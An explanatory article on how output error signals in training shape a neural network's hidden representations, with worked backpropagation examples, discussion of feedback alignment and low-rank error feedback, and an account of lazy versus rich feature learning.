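# How error signals from known outcomes shape a neural network's internal representations

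## Networks, known outcomes and hidden layers

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. People choose how to arrange the units, gather examples with known correct outputs, and run a training procedure that adjusts the connections between units until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones. No programmer writes the rule that connects input to output. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and the language models behind chat assistants owe much of their ability to this kind of training.

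The training examples specify what the network should output, but not what should happen in the hidden layers between input and output. Researchers who examine those layers after training still find organised structure, such as units that respond to edges in an image or to brackets and quotation marks in a text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers were already asking in the 1980s how errors at the output produce this structure and how far the correct outputs determine it. These questions still bear on whether anyone can predict what a trained network will do with unfamiliar inputs.

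### Units, weights and a small example

Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, gives a description of the parts that still holds. Each unit has an activity, which is a number, and each connection between units has a weight, which is also a number. To find a unit's activity, one first multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds into it by the weight on the connection, and adds up the results together with a constant, the bias:

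total input = bias + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

Each unit then applies a nonlinear function to its total input. A threshold unit has activity 1 when the total exceeds a set value and 0 otherwise. A smoother choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any total x to a value between 0 and 1. Without a nonlinearity, additional layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Activities change with every input, but only training changes the weights and biases.

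*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) opens its argument with the exclusive-or problem, which has only four cases but is enough to illustrate training. Each case has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct output, called the target, is 1 only when exactly one input is 1. Suppose first that the network has a single output unit, which adds its two weighted inputs and its bias and applies no nonlinearity. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the targets, and can be half the sum of the squared differences over the four cases.

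Gradient descent is a way of lowering the loss in small steps. For each weight one works out the derivative of the loss, that is, the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight grew, and then moves the weight a little in the opposite direction:

change in weight = −ε × (derivative of the loss with respect to that weight)

where ε is a small positive number, the learning rate. Let ε be 0.1 and let both weights and the bias start at zero. Every output is then 0, two of the four cases are wrong by 1, and the loss is 1. The derivative comes to −2 for the bias and −1 for each weight, so the first step raises the bias to 0.2 and the weights to 0.1.

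| Inputs | Target | Output at the start | After one step | After many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Loss | | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The loss falls and then stays at 0.50, with both weights back at zero and the bias at 0.5. The procedure has worked correctly. For a network of this sort, the loss plotted over all possible settings of the weights forms a bowl, and as Hinton explains, gradient descent is sure to find the bottom. Here the bottom is a network that outputs 0.5 in every case, because neither input alone is evidence about the target. When the first input is 1, for example, the target is 1 in one case and 0 in the other.

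Rumelhart and colleagues point out that a third input would remove the difficulty, provided that it is 1 only when the first two are both 1. Gradient descent on the same output unit then reaches a loss of zero, with a weight of 1 on each original input, −2 on the new one, and no bias. The third input does not have to come from outside, either. A threshold unit placed between the inputs and the output, with a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, comes on in exactly the same case, and for the output unit it is simply one more input. A unit in that position, for which the task gives no target, is a hidden unit, and a layer of them is a hidden layer. (In this instance the three researchers picked the hidden unit's weights themselves, to show that a solution exists.)

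Practical tasks have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Hinton gives the example of recognizing an object that may be black or white. The brightness of a single pixel is then no evidence for or against the object, so direct connections from pixels to object names cannot recognize it. Units in between have to extract relations among pixels, starting with edges.

### Where known outcomes come from

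People often supply the targets, for example by labeling photographs "dog" or "bicycle". Other targets come from measurement. If a network forecasts tomorrow's rainfall, the target is the amount that actually falls. Targets can also come from the data itself. To train a language model, developers feed the network the beginning of an existing text and compare its prediction with the word, or often the word fragment, that actually follows. Every position in the text provides a target this way, so nobody has to label anything.

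A network that predicts the next word assigns a probability to each word in the vocabulary, so its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next word, rather than a squared difference. The loss is about 1.39 if that probability was 0.25, about 0.69 if it was 0.5, and zero if it was 1.

In all of these cases, an outcome is "known" because the training procedure compares the network's output with it, whether or not it is true. An annotator may mistake a wolf for a dog, or a rain gauge may leak, and the procedure will use the faulty target exactly as it would a correct one.

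Hinton distinguishes supervised procedures, which need a teacher to specify the whole desired output, from reinforcement procedures, which need only a reward, a single number that evaluates the output. In one of his examples, Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained a network to pronounce English text, one letter at a time, from a window of seven letters. It had 26 output units, 21 for features of articulation and 5 for stress and syllable boundaries. A target gives each unit its own error, with a size and a direction, whereas a reward would give one number for the whole attempt at the sound. The procedure would then have to find out by trial which of the 26 activities should have been different.

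Hinton's third class of learning procedures, unsupervised procedures, capture regularities in their inputs without any further information. Next-word prediction fits this class in that it learns only from text, but its mechanics are supervised because it uses the difference between an output and a target. Hinton notes that one kind of procedure can often be converted into another. How errors shape hidden layers depends on the mechanics, so labels, measurements and next words can all be treated as targets. Rewards are a separate case, even though developers of chat assistants commonly use them in a later stage of training.

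### What is inside

A hidden layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces in that layer. The pronunciation network's hidden layer had 80 units, so its representation of a seven-letter window is a list of 80 numbers. The encoder is the part of the network that computes this list from the input, and the head is the part that computes the output from the list. Together they make up the predictor, the function from input to output, written f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the encoder and g is the head. In a network with many hidden layers, the encoder can end after any of them, depending on the purpose.

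The loss depends only on the predictor f. Two networks with different encoders and suitably matched heads can have the same predictor, in which case comparing their outputs with the targets cannot distinguish them.

A feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a wheel" or "is in the plural", that a representation may encode. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes that researchers sometimes use "feature" for such a property and sometimes for a component of the network, such as a unit or a direction in the space of activities. It connects this confusion with the philosophical distinction between the vehicle of a representation (the internal state that does the encoding) and its content (what the state stands for). Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the space of activities, which is the vehicle sense, while Yetman (2025), in *Representation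 in large language models*, uses the word for the content. The content sense is more useful for studying how training builds representations, because one can then ask which features a layer encodes, and by what pattern, without the definition already settling the answer.

### When a pattern counts as a representation

Engineers use the term "representation" loosely. By the definition just given, any activity in any hidden layer represents the input, even in an untrained network with random weights. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort the stricter notions by what they add. On the loosest view, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. A second view requires that the information be relevant to some goal, or be in a format that a later stage could use. The signals leaving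 the retina, for example, contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form so tangled that they need much more processing before a simple readout could identify the object. The third view requires that the system actually use the state, so that the state has a causal effect on what comes after.

The loose view lets mathematicians study hidden layers without first settling what counts as a representation, but it is far too broad as an account of what a pattern stands for. Information in the technical sense is only statistical dependence, meaning that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the type of ink available at the factory where it was printed. Somebody who navigates by the map relies only on the information about the streets.

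*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-part working test taken from the philosopher Rosa Cao. A pattern of activity counts as a representation of something if one can reliably decode that content from the pattern, and if intervening on the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way.

To test whether hidden activities encode a feature, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts the feature from those activities. It is often no more than a weighted sum passed through a logistic function. To test whether the network uses the feature, they have to change the activities themselves. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a simple case. Suppose a probe finds a pattern in a language model that appears to encode whether the word "these" is singular or plural. Researchers edit that pattern from plural to singular and let the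 rest of the network run. If "apple" becomes more likely relative to "apples" than it was before, the model was using the pattern for grammatical number. If nothing changes, the probe could decode the information but this computation did not use it. Because this can happen, decoding a feature is only weak evidence that the network uses it.

A change "in the expected way" is one that fits the feature the pattern supposedly encodes. This requirement matters because almost any strong enough interference will alter a network's output, and such damage shows only that the network needed those units for something. Some philosophers also require that a pattern be capable of misrepresenting, so that it makes sense to say the pattern is wrong about the input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts criteria from Harding that include this requirement.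 The two-part test is enough for most experiments on networks, but it can confirm or reject only features that somebody has thought to look for, and Barez and colleagues allow that networks may encode things for which people have no word.

### The perceptron, and what changed in 1986

The idea of putting units between input and output is older than that of training them. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, proposed a model of how a brain might store information and recognise things. Machines built on that model had an intermediate layer whose units responded to various combinations of inputs. Training adjusted only the connections from this layer to the output. When an output was wrong, the training rule changed its incoming weights by a fixed amount in the direction that would correct it. If any setting of those weights could give the right output in every case, the rule was certain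 to find one.

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) contrast their procedure with the perceptron. A perceptron's intermediate units, which they call "feature analysers", have input connections "fixed by hand". The units therefore learn no representations, and the three do not count them as true hidden units. "Fixed by hand" is a slight simplification. *Rosenblatt Research Trends*, an account of the perceptron project, describes the connections in the brain's association areas as increasingly random, and Rosenblatt likewise wired much of his intermediate layer at random. The contrast still holds, because training does not change those connections in a perceptron.

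A perceptron can still contain something worth calling a representation. A feature analyser that comes on when both inputs are on would pass the two-part test, since one can decode the conjunction from it and switching it off changes the output as predicted. But a perceptron has no way to acquire such a unit. If the designer has supplied the right analysers, training finds the weights that use them. If not, the output sticks as it did in the table above. Minsky and Papert worked within the same limits in their 1969 analysis. They asked what preprocessing the intermediate units must do for a task to be solvable and, as Hinton notes, generally took that preprocessing as given.

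In their 1985 report, Rumelhart and colleagues list three ways researchers had responded to the lack of a learning rule for hidden units. Some used unsupervised learning rules, but nothing in these rules pushes the units towards the features the task requires. Others built in an internal representation that seemed reasonable in advance. The rest looked for a procedure that could learn a representation adequate to the task. Backpropagation is one such procedure, and it uses the output error to compute a correction for every hidden unit.

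Such a procedure has to settle when each hidden unit should be active, and in 1986 Rumelhart and colleagues observed that this "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". "Deciding" is a figure of speech, since the procedure consists of derivatives of the loss, and the loss is defined only in terms of outputs and targets. A network can solve the exclusive-or problem with a hidden unit that comes on only when both inputs are on. It can also solve it with a hidden unit that has a threshold of 0.5 and comes on when at least one input is on, provided that the unit's weight to the output is 2 and the direct weights from the inputs to the output are −1 each. The first unit represents "both" and the second "at least one", yet the two networks fit the four targets equally well. If the task gives no target for a hidden unit, what determines what the unit represents?

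## How an output error reaches a hidden unit

A hidden unit has no target of its own, but its activity affects outputs that do. Its error signal is the derivative of the loss with respect to its activity, which measures how much the loss would change if the unit were slightly more active and the network's weights stayed the same. Backpropagation computes this derivative for every hidden unit.

### The credit-assignment problem

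When an output is wrong, many weights have contributed to the error, and others may have reduced it. Working out how much each weight contributed is the credit-assignment problem. This is easy for weights that lead directly to an output unit, because that unit has a target. A weight that leads to a hidden unit affects the loss only indirectly, through the unit's activity, its outgoing weights, and any further layers.

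Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight in one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Rumelhart and colleagues point out in their 1985 report that the backward pass has the same computational complexity as the forward pass. One could also estimate these derivatives by changing the weights slightly, one at a time, and rerunning the network to measure how the loss changes. That would take one extra run per weight for each example, or a billion extra runs for a network with a billion weights. The 1985 report also acknowledges that Parker and Le Cun independently arrived at procedures similar to backpropagation.

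### The two passes

In the forward pass, the program computes the activity of each layer from the layer before it and stores the results. It then compares the output with the target. If the loss is half the squared difference and the output unit simply adds up its inputs, the output's error signal is

output error signal = output − target

The backward pass relies on the chain rule of calculus. If a first quantity affects a second, which in turn affects a third, the effect of the first on the third is the product of the two rates of change. A hidden unit affects each unit in the next layer in proportion to the weight between them, and those units already have error signals. So one multiplies each of these signals by the connecting weight, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's own nonlinearity:

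hidden error signal = slope × (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …)

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the hidden unit's outgoing weights, and δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the error signals of the units they lead to. The slope is the rate at which the hidden unit's activity rises with its total input. The same formula gives the error signals for each lower layer in turn, back to the first hidden layer.

Once every unit has an error signal, each weight changes according to one rule:

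change in weight = −ε × (error signal of the receiving unit) × (activity of the sending unit)

The rule includes the sending unit's activity because it determines how much a change in the weight affects the receiving unit. If the sending unit is inactive, changing the weight has no effect on this example, so the rule does not change it. Because of the minus sign, a positive error signal makes the receiving unit less active and a negative one makes it more active.

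This procedure cannot train the perceptron's threshold units because their slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, which stops the error from passing back through them. The logistic function has a usable slope, y(1 − y) for a unit with activity y. This slope is greatest when y is 0.5, and Rumelhart and colleagues observe that weights therefore change most for units that are not yet committed to being on or off.

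### One correction, worked in full

Many later networks use a simpler nonlinearity, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Its activity equals its total input when that input is positive and is zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not.

An example network has two inputs, three hidden ReLUs and one output unit that adds up its weighted inputs, with no biases. The input is (1, 2), the target is 1, and the outgoing weights of the hidden units are 2, −1 and 3. Unit 1 has incoming weights 0.5 and 0.25, so its total input is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, and the ReLU outputs 1. Units 2 and 3, calculated the same way, output 0.5 and 0. The network's output is therefore 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0 = 1.5. This is 0.5 too high, so the loss, which is half the squared error, is 0.125.

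Backpropagation multiplies the output's error signal of 0.5 by each hidden unit's outgoing weight. Unit 1 gets 2 × 0.5 = 1 and unit 2 gets −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. For unit 3 the product is 1.5, but the unit is inactive, so its slope and error signal are both zero. The table shows one step with a learning rate of 0.01.

| Hidden unit | Incoming weights | Total input | Activity | Outgoing weight | Error signal | New incoming weights | New activity |
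|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 0.49, 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.105, 0.21 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.2, −0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.2, −0.4 | 0 |

The second incoming weight of each active unit changes twice as much as the first, because the second input is twice as large. The outgoing weights change by the same rule, with the output as the receiving unit, and become 1.995, −1.0025 and 3. The new output is 1.995 × 0.95 − 1.0025 × 0.525, or about 1.369, and the loss falls to about 0.068.

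Unit 3 receives no correction to its incoming or outgoing weights, because a small change to any of them would leave the output unchanged. The error signal doesn't reflect the effect of larger changes. If unit 3 had an outgoing weight of −3, switching it on would have helped to lower the output, but its error signal would still have been zero. A ReLU that is inactive on every training example gets no correction from any of them.

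### What the signal contains and what it lacks

For each example, backpropagation gives each hidden unit an error signal with a direction and a size. Unit 1's signal of 1 means that the loss would rise at a rate of 1 as the unit's total input rose. The signal does not specify a feature for the unit to detect, such as edges, wheels or plurals.

The signal also depends on how the rest of the network currently uses the hidden unit's activity, so the task alone doesn't determine the right activity for that unit. Units 1 and 2 got opposite corrections from the same output error because their outgoing weights had opposite signs. If unit 2's outgoing weight had been positive, the correction for an output that was too high would have made the unit less active instead of more active.

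Features begin to form when corrections from different examples add up. Suppose the same network, with its original weights, must also learn to output 4 for the input (2, 0). The three hidden units have activities 1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the output is 3. This is 1 too low, so the hidden error signals are −2, 1 and −3. Unit 3 is active this time, so it gets a correction.

For unit 1, the derivatives for its two incoming weights are (1, 2) from the first example and (−4, 0) from the second, which sum to (−3, 2). A step at a learning rate of 0.01 therefore raises its first weight by 0.03 and lowers its second by 0.02, making the unit more responsive to the first input and less responsive to the second. This contrast developed even though the training data supplied only two inputs and two targets. In general, a hidden unit's incoming weights move towards inputs for which more activity in the unit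 would lower the loss and away from those for which it would raise the loss. The error signals determine how much each input counts. The networks that learned mirror symmetry and family relationships in 1986 acquired their hidden features through sums like this.

The signal also gives the slope of the loss only at the current weights, and the slope may be quite different a short distance away. With a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the single step in the table would have moved every weight in the direction the slope indicated, but too far. The output would have gone from 1.5 to about 0.21, well past the target, and the loss would have risen from 0.125 to about 0.315.

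Training in small steps can also leave a network stuck at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though better weights exist elsewhere. In hundreds of runs on the exclusive-or problem, Rumelhart and colleagues encountered a local minimum twice, both times in a network with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. The network handled two of the four cases correctly and gave 0.5 for the other two, and more training only made its weights larger. In their 1986 paper, they wrote that they had seen this problem only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. A few extra connections provided ways around these minima.

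### Why hidden units need different starting weights

Backpropagation cannot make two hidden units different if they begin the same. If all three hidden units in the example start with incoming weights of 0.3 and 0.3 and an outgoing weight of 1, then on the input (1, 2) each has an activity of 0.9, the output is 2.7, and each gets an error signal of 1.7. The update changes each unit's incoming weights to 0.283 and 0.266 and its outgoing weight to about 0.985. The units are still identical, so every later example will also change them identically. Together they can compute only what a single hidden unit with three times the outgoing weight could.

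Starting every weight at zero is worse still. The hidden error signals are then zero because the outgoing weights are zero, and the outgoing weights cannot change because the hidden units are inactive. (The network without hidden units in the earlier exclusive-or example could start from zero because its output unit had a target and its inputs were not all zero.)

Rumelhart and colleagues started with small random weights so that hidden units could develop differently. In their mirror-symmetry network, these weights lay between −0.3 and 0.3. Even tiny differences in the weights give the units slightly different activities and error signals, and the corrections can then make the units more different.

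Random starting weights also determine some of what the targets leave open. If two runs use the same examples, learning rate and arrangement of units, and change the weights only after a full sweep through the examples, gradient descent involves no further chance, so any difference between the runs must come from their starting weights. These weights at least determine which hidden unit takes on which role, since swapping two hidden units together with all their connections leaves the network's predictions unchanged. They may also lead to a different solution. In one exclusive-or run of 558 sweeps through the four cases, Rumelhart and colleagues found that the single hidden unit had come to respond when neither input was on. This unit carries the same information as the "at least one" unit described above, with the sign reversed, and differs from the "both" unit that they had set by hand.

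### Whether the error has to take the exact route

The backward pass reuses each forward weight in the opposite direction. A computer can look the weight up, but in a brain, signals travel one way along a connection. A separate set of return connections would need matching strengths, and nobody has found a mechanism that keeps the two sets matched. Rumelhart and colleagues conceded in 1986 that their procedure was not a plausible model of learning in brains. The difficulty of keeping the weights matched became known as the weight transport problem, and it also raises the question of how accurate a hidden unit's error signal has to be in an artificial network.

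In 2016, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced feedback alignment, which replaces the forward weights in the backward pass with fixed random numbers. In *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026) describe its results on simple tasks as similar to those of backpropagation.

The worked example shows why it is surprising that this works at all. Suppose the backward pass uses 0.5, 1 and −2 in place of the outgoing weights 2, −1 and 3. The hidden error signals are now 0.25, 0.5 and 0. Unit 1 still becomes less active, which lowers the output, but unit 2 also becomes less active, which raises the output by the same amount. The output does fall, to about 1.494, but only because the outgoing weights, which get their error directly from the output, have changed.

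The forward weights, however, gradually come to resemble the random feedback weights. One can see why from the rule for changing weights. Call a hidden unit's feedback weight b and the output error e. If the unit is active, a step changes its activity by −ε × b × e × |x|², where |x|² is the sum of the squared inputs (5 in the example). At the next step the outgoing weight changes by −ε times the new output error times the unit's activity. The part of this change that comes from the earlier shift in activity is therefore

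ε² × b × (old error) × (new error) × |x|²

After a small step, the old and new errors on an example usually have the same sign, so their product is positive and this part of the change has the same sign as b. Over many steps, this pulls each outgoing weight towards its feedback weight. As the two sets of weights align, the signals sent through the random feedback weights get closer to the true derivatives. The arbitrary feedback path becomes informative because the hidden layer and the head adapt to it.

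Feedback alignment works less well in deeper networks. Boeshertz and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had one to four convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. With standard methods for turning gradients into weight changes, accuracy under feedback alignment fell as they added layers. In the four-layer network, only the upper layers aligned with their feedback weights.

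They trace much of the failure to a lack of variety in the corrections. Their measure, effective rank, is roughly the number of distinct directions that contribute substantially. Over the course of training, the effective rank of the gradients came close to its maximum of 100 under backpropagation but ended at 12 under feedback alignment. The features entering the final classifier were also much lower-dimensional under feedback alignment. To test whether this lack of variety was a cause, they switched to Muon, an optimiser that gives every direction in an update the same size. Accuracy in the four-layer network rose from 59.5% with AdamW, a standard optimiser, to 69.5% with Muon. When they instead restricted each update to its two or five largest directions, feedback alignment failed badly, whereas backpropagation was affected much less.

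### Error feedback with few dimensions

That last comparison suggests that a small number of directions may be enough if they are good ones. Hanut and Kadmon (2025) tested this idea in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*. A hidden layer often has far more units than the network has outputs. In the worked example, the output error is one number, and the signal at each of the three hidden units is that number multiplied by a fixed weight, except at unit 3, where the zero slope makes the signal zero. With ten classes, the output error has ten components, yet a layer of 512 units receives 512 error signals. Hanut and Kadmon asked how many independent numbers those signals need to carry.

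In this design, error signals pass from one layer to the one below in two stages. A matrix P first compresses the upper layer's error signals to r numbers, and a matrix Q then maps those numbers to the units of the lower layer. The rank r is the dimension of the feedback, and the experimenter can set it without making the layers narrower. Each unit's error signal is still multiplied by the slope of that unit's nonlinearity.

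Fixed random choices of P and Q do not work well when r is small. In a network without nonlinearities, this is because no correction reaches the hidden layer if an error lies in a direction that P discards, so training there can stop while the outputs are still wrong. Hanut and Kadmon therefore train both matrices alongside the forward weights. Q changes according to the lower layer's activity and the compressed error, much as the forward weights do. P follows a version of Oja's rule, a procedure that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, so that the r numbers cover the largest part of the error.

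They first tried this on CIFAR-10 with four fully connected layers of 512 ReLUs, and compared the network's test accuracy with that of the same network trained by backpropagation. Feedback of rank 10, the number of classes, was enough to match backpropagation's accuracy, whether they restricted one layer or all of them. The earlier layers did well even below rank 10. With 50, 75 or 100 classes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories, accuracy again matched backpropagation's once the rank equalled the number of classes. A network with only 64 units per layer and unrestricted feedback did significantly worse than the wide network with restricted feedback. The wide network evidently still used its many units, although the error reached them through a few numbers.

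The method also worked in a convolutional network, where feedback alignment usually performs poorly. Cutting the rank to a half or a quarter of each layer's width made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy dropped noticeably at one eighth, where the narrowest layer, 64 channels wide, received only eight dimensions of feedback for ten classes. In a transformer trained to classify images, the type of network behind current language models, rank 10 again gave accuracy comparable to backpropagation's and sometimes slightly better. These were all small image tasks, and next-word prediction, which has many thousands of possible outputs, could require feedback of far higher rank.

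*Feedback Alignment Meets Low-Rank Manifolds* describes another method that replaces random feedback with structured feedback. It reports 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which it describes as comparable to backpropagation. The method also gives the layers a local loss for alignment, so the better feedback path may not be the only reason for this accuracy.

These results are consistent with the failure that Boeshertz and colleagues found, because they used fixed random feedback weights, while Hanut and Kadmon train theirs to follow the network's actual errors. Together, the experiments indicate that a hidden layer can learn from a heavily compressed error signal, as long as the compression keeps the directions that matter for the task.

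Networks with equal accuracy can still learn different features. Hanut and Kadmon then studied a simple model of early vision, with two convolutional layers representing the retina and three representing later visual areas. They examined the receptive fields of the retinal units, which are the image patterns the units respond to. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that a narrow forward connection out of the retina produced centre-surround receptive fields, which respond to a spot that contrasts with its surroundings, and that a wider connection produced units that respond to edges at a particular orientation.

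Hanut and Kadmon suspected that the narrow connection had this effect because it also restricted the error signals going back. When they kept the forward connection wide and restricted only the feedback, centre-surround fields appeared. When they narrowed the forward connection to four channels but sent the retinal layers a full-dimensional error signal from a later layer, oriented fields appeared. They do not claim that this explains how real retinas develop, since there is no evidence that error signals travel from the cortex back to the retina. The comparison also relies on visualised receptive fields in one small architecture. Still, with the wide forward connection, the images, labels and layers were the same whether the feedback was full or restricted, so the difference in features came from how the error reached the hidden units.

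## Whether training changes the hidden layer, and in what order

Backpropagation can give every hidden unit an error signal and still leave the hidden layer almost unchanged. The network may still fit its targets, but its hidden features then come from the random starting weights, not the targets. Researchers call this lazy training. In rich training, the hidden representations change substantially. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, report that researchers disagree about how to define feature learning but agree that, at a minimum, the same input must produce different hidden-layer activities after training than before.

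### Fitting the targets with a nearly fixed hidden layer

In lazy training, unlike in a perceptron, every weight can change, and each does change a little. If each of a network's 10,000 hidden units moves the output by 0.0001 in the same direction, the output moves by 1, even though no single unit changes much.

As long as the changes stay small, the output depends on the weights almost linearly:

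f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, θ₀ is their values before training, and ∇f(x; θ₀) lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. These derivatives depend on the input, the architecture and the starting weights, but not on the targets. They therefore act as fixed features, and training only determines how much each one contributes to the output.

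The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by multiplying their lists of derivatives, weight by weight, and adding up the products:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

K(x, x′) measures how much a correction on x′ also changes the output on x. If the output on x′ is too high by e, a gradient step with learning rate ε changes the output on x by about −ε × e × K(x, x′).

The three-unit network from the worked example can be used to test the kernel's predictions. The kernel of the input (1, 2) with itself is the sum of two contributions. The outgoing weights contribute the squared activities, 1 + 0.25. The incoming weights of the two active units contribute their squared outgoing weights times the squared length of the input, (4 + 1) × 5. The total is 26.25. With an error of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, the output should fall by 0.131, from 1.5 to 1.369, which matches the full calculation.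 The kernel between this input and (2, 0) is 11.1, so the same step also lowers the second output, from 3 to about 2.94, even though its target is 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the kernel predicts a first output of 0.19, but the true value is about 0.21 because the larger step changes the derivatives themselves, which the linear formula does not account for.

In lazy training the derivatives hardly change, so a single kernel, computed before training starts, describes the whole run. With a squared loss and small steps, one can even calculate the final predictor without training the network, using a standard formula called kernel ridge regression. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that networks enter this regime as their hidden layers become infinitely wide, provided that the starting weights shrink in the usual way, in proportion to 1/√width. Simon and colleagues credit the theory with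 accurate predictions of how well such networks do on new inputs. It also tends to overestimate how many examples an ordinary network needs, because it leaves out feature learning. (They cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models comes close to this regime.)

### How the output scale makes training lazy or rich

Nobody needs infinite width to produce lazy training, since a multiplier on the output is enough. Take a network with n hidden units and the output

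f(x) = (α/n) × (a₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₙReLU(wₙ·x))

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i, aᵢ is its outgoing weight, and α is a number that the experimenter sets. To raise the output by 1, training has to raise the average of the n terms in brackets by 1/α. That is 10 if α is 0.1, but only about 0.03 if α is 30. With a large multiplier, tiny changes in the weights are enough to remove the error, and once the error is gone nothing pushes the hidden units any further.

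Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 demonstration of this by Chizat and colleagues. A "student" network with 200 ReLUs trains on two-number inputs, with targets supplied by a "teacher" network with three ReLUs. With α at 0.1, the student's incoming weights grew considerably and gathered around the three directions to which the teacher's units respond. With α at 30, the loss still fell even though these weights barely moved.

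The two students had the same form and the same teacher, so a falling loss is not evidence that a hidden layer has found the structure behind its targets. Having only two inputs did make the task easier for the lazy student, however. In two dimensions, 200 random directions are on average less than two degrees apart, so the student had units close to each of the teacher's directions before training. With hundreds of inputs, random units would leave most directions uncovered, and a lazy network would depend on the directions its starting weights happened to cover.

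Very wide networks can also learn features if their designers scale the last layer's weights in proportion to 1/width instead of 1/√width. The hidden units then have to shift considerably to change the output, so the network keeps learning features however wide its layers become. Whether a network learns features therefore depends partly on this scaling, even when the data and targets stay the same.

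### Finding the directions that matter

Theorists often study the benefits of rich training using multi-index models, in which the input has many numbers but the target depends only on a few weighted sums of them. For instance, an input might have 1,000 numbers, and the target might be the square of one weighted sum. Each weighted sum corresponds to a direction in the space of inputs. A network with fixed features has to divide them among all the directions that might matter, whereas rich training can turn the hidden units towards the few that do. Simon and colleagues list several proofs that, for this reason, nonlinear networks learn such targets from fewer examples than kernel methods do.

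Something similar appears to happen outside these models. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the first layer of a trained network approximately obeys a formula they call the neural feature ansatz:

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average over inputs of ∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ

W₁ is the matrix of first-layer weights. The matrix on the left measures how strongly the first layer responds to each direction in the input. On the right, ∇ₓf is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, not its weights. The average there, called the average gradient outer product, measures how much the output varies along each input direction.

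Suppose that a trained network computes (x₁ + x₂)² from three independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its slope is 2(x₁ + x₂) times the vector (1, 1, 0), and the average on the right is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| x₂ | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the ansatz holds, every first-layer unit gives equal weight to x₁ and x₂ and none to x₃. The hidden layer therefore discards everything that does not affect the output, including the difference between x₁ and x₂.

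Simon and colleagues call the rule heuristic and inexact, with only partial theoretical explanations so far, though it often predicts the strongest directions in the first layer very well. Both sides of the formula describe the trained network, so it relates the first layer to the function the network has learned but cannot be used to predict whether training will reach the right function.

### How many examples it takes

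Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, worked out when gradient descent finds the directions in a multi-index model. Their inputs are unstructured random numbers, and training adjusts only the incoming weights of the hidden units. The answer depends on whether a direction is easy or hard. If the target is the larger of two weighted sums, z₁ and z₂, a high target is evidence that z₁ + z₂ is high, so the sum is an easy direction. The difference z₁ − z₂ is a hard direction because the target doesn't show which of the two was larger.

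Gradient descent starts to find the easy directions within a number of steps that does not grow with the number of input dimensions. Montanari and Wang prove that after any such fixed number of steps, in the limit of very many input dimensions, the weights still have almost no component along the hard directions. By then the gradient is small, and what happens next depends on the curvature of the loss. If the loss curves downwards along a hard direction, a tiny random component in that direction will grow. Whether it curves downwards depends on the number of examples per input dimension, and Montanari and Wang derive a formula for the threshold.

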